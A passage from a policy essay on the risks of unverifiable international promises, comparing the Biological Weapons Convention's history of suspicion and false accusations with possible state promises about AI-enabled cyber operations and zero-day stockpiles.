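Suspicion can also weaken an honest state's internal restraints, because officials who believe that a rival is cheating may stop objecting when their own government considers doing the same. If this reduced the state's expected internal loss from 6 to 2, its total expected loss from a breach worth 10 would be only 8, and it would start cheating too. This could happen even if the rival had been honest all along. Smirnov's argument that Nixon had lied would have weakened the objections of any colleague with scruples about the treaty.

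False accusations are another risk. The Soviet Union began accusing the United States of using biological weapons in 1949, most famously during the Korean War, and kept making such claims for decades. Leitenberg says all of them were fabrications. They began long before the convention, so governments do not need an unverifiable treaty to make false charges, but the convention gave an innocent government no inspection procedure for answering them. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control* describes how the United States still questions whether Russia and China have ended their former programmes, while Russia accuses the United States of doing banned research in foreign laboratories.

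A promise about AI could lead to similar accusations. A government could claim that its rival was hoarding thousands of zero-days, and the rival could not prove that it had none. Careful listeners would give little weight to an accusation without evidence, since a dishonest government can make one at any time. Voters and nervous officials might take it more seriously, particularly after an unexplained attack.

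A promise that nobody can check might also make people careless. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared the plan would create a false impression of effective verification, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. A promise with no verification is less likely to mislead experts, but a laboratory might still use it to justify spending less on protecting its models from theft.

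Governments can avoid some of these problems by setting rules for themselves instead of exchanging promises. Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet commitment, so the later discovery of Soviet cheating did not invalidate his reasons. A government that fears accidents could likewise order its officers to supervise AI intrusions. It could publish the order and invite other governments to copy it, without claiming that they had done so.
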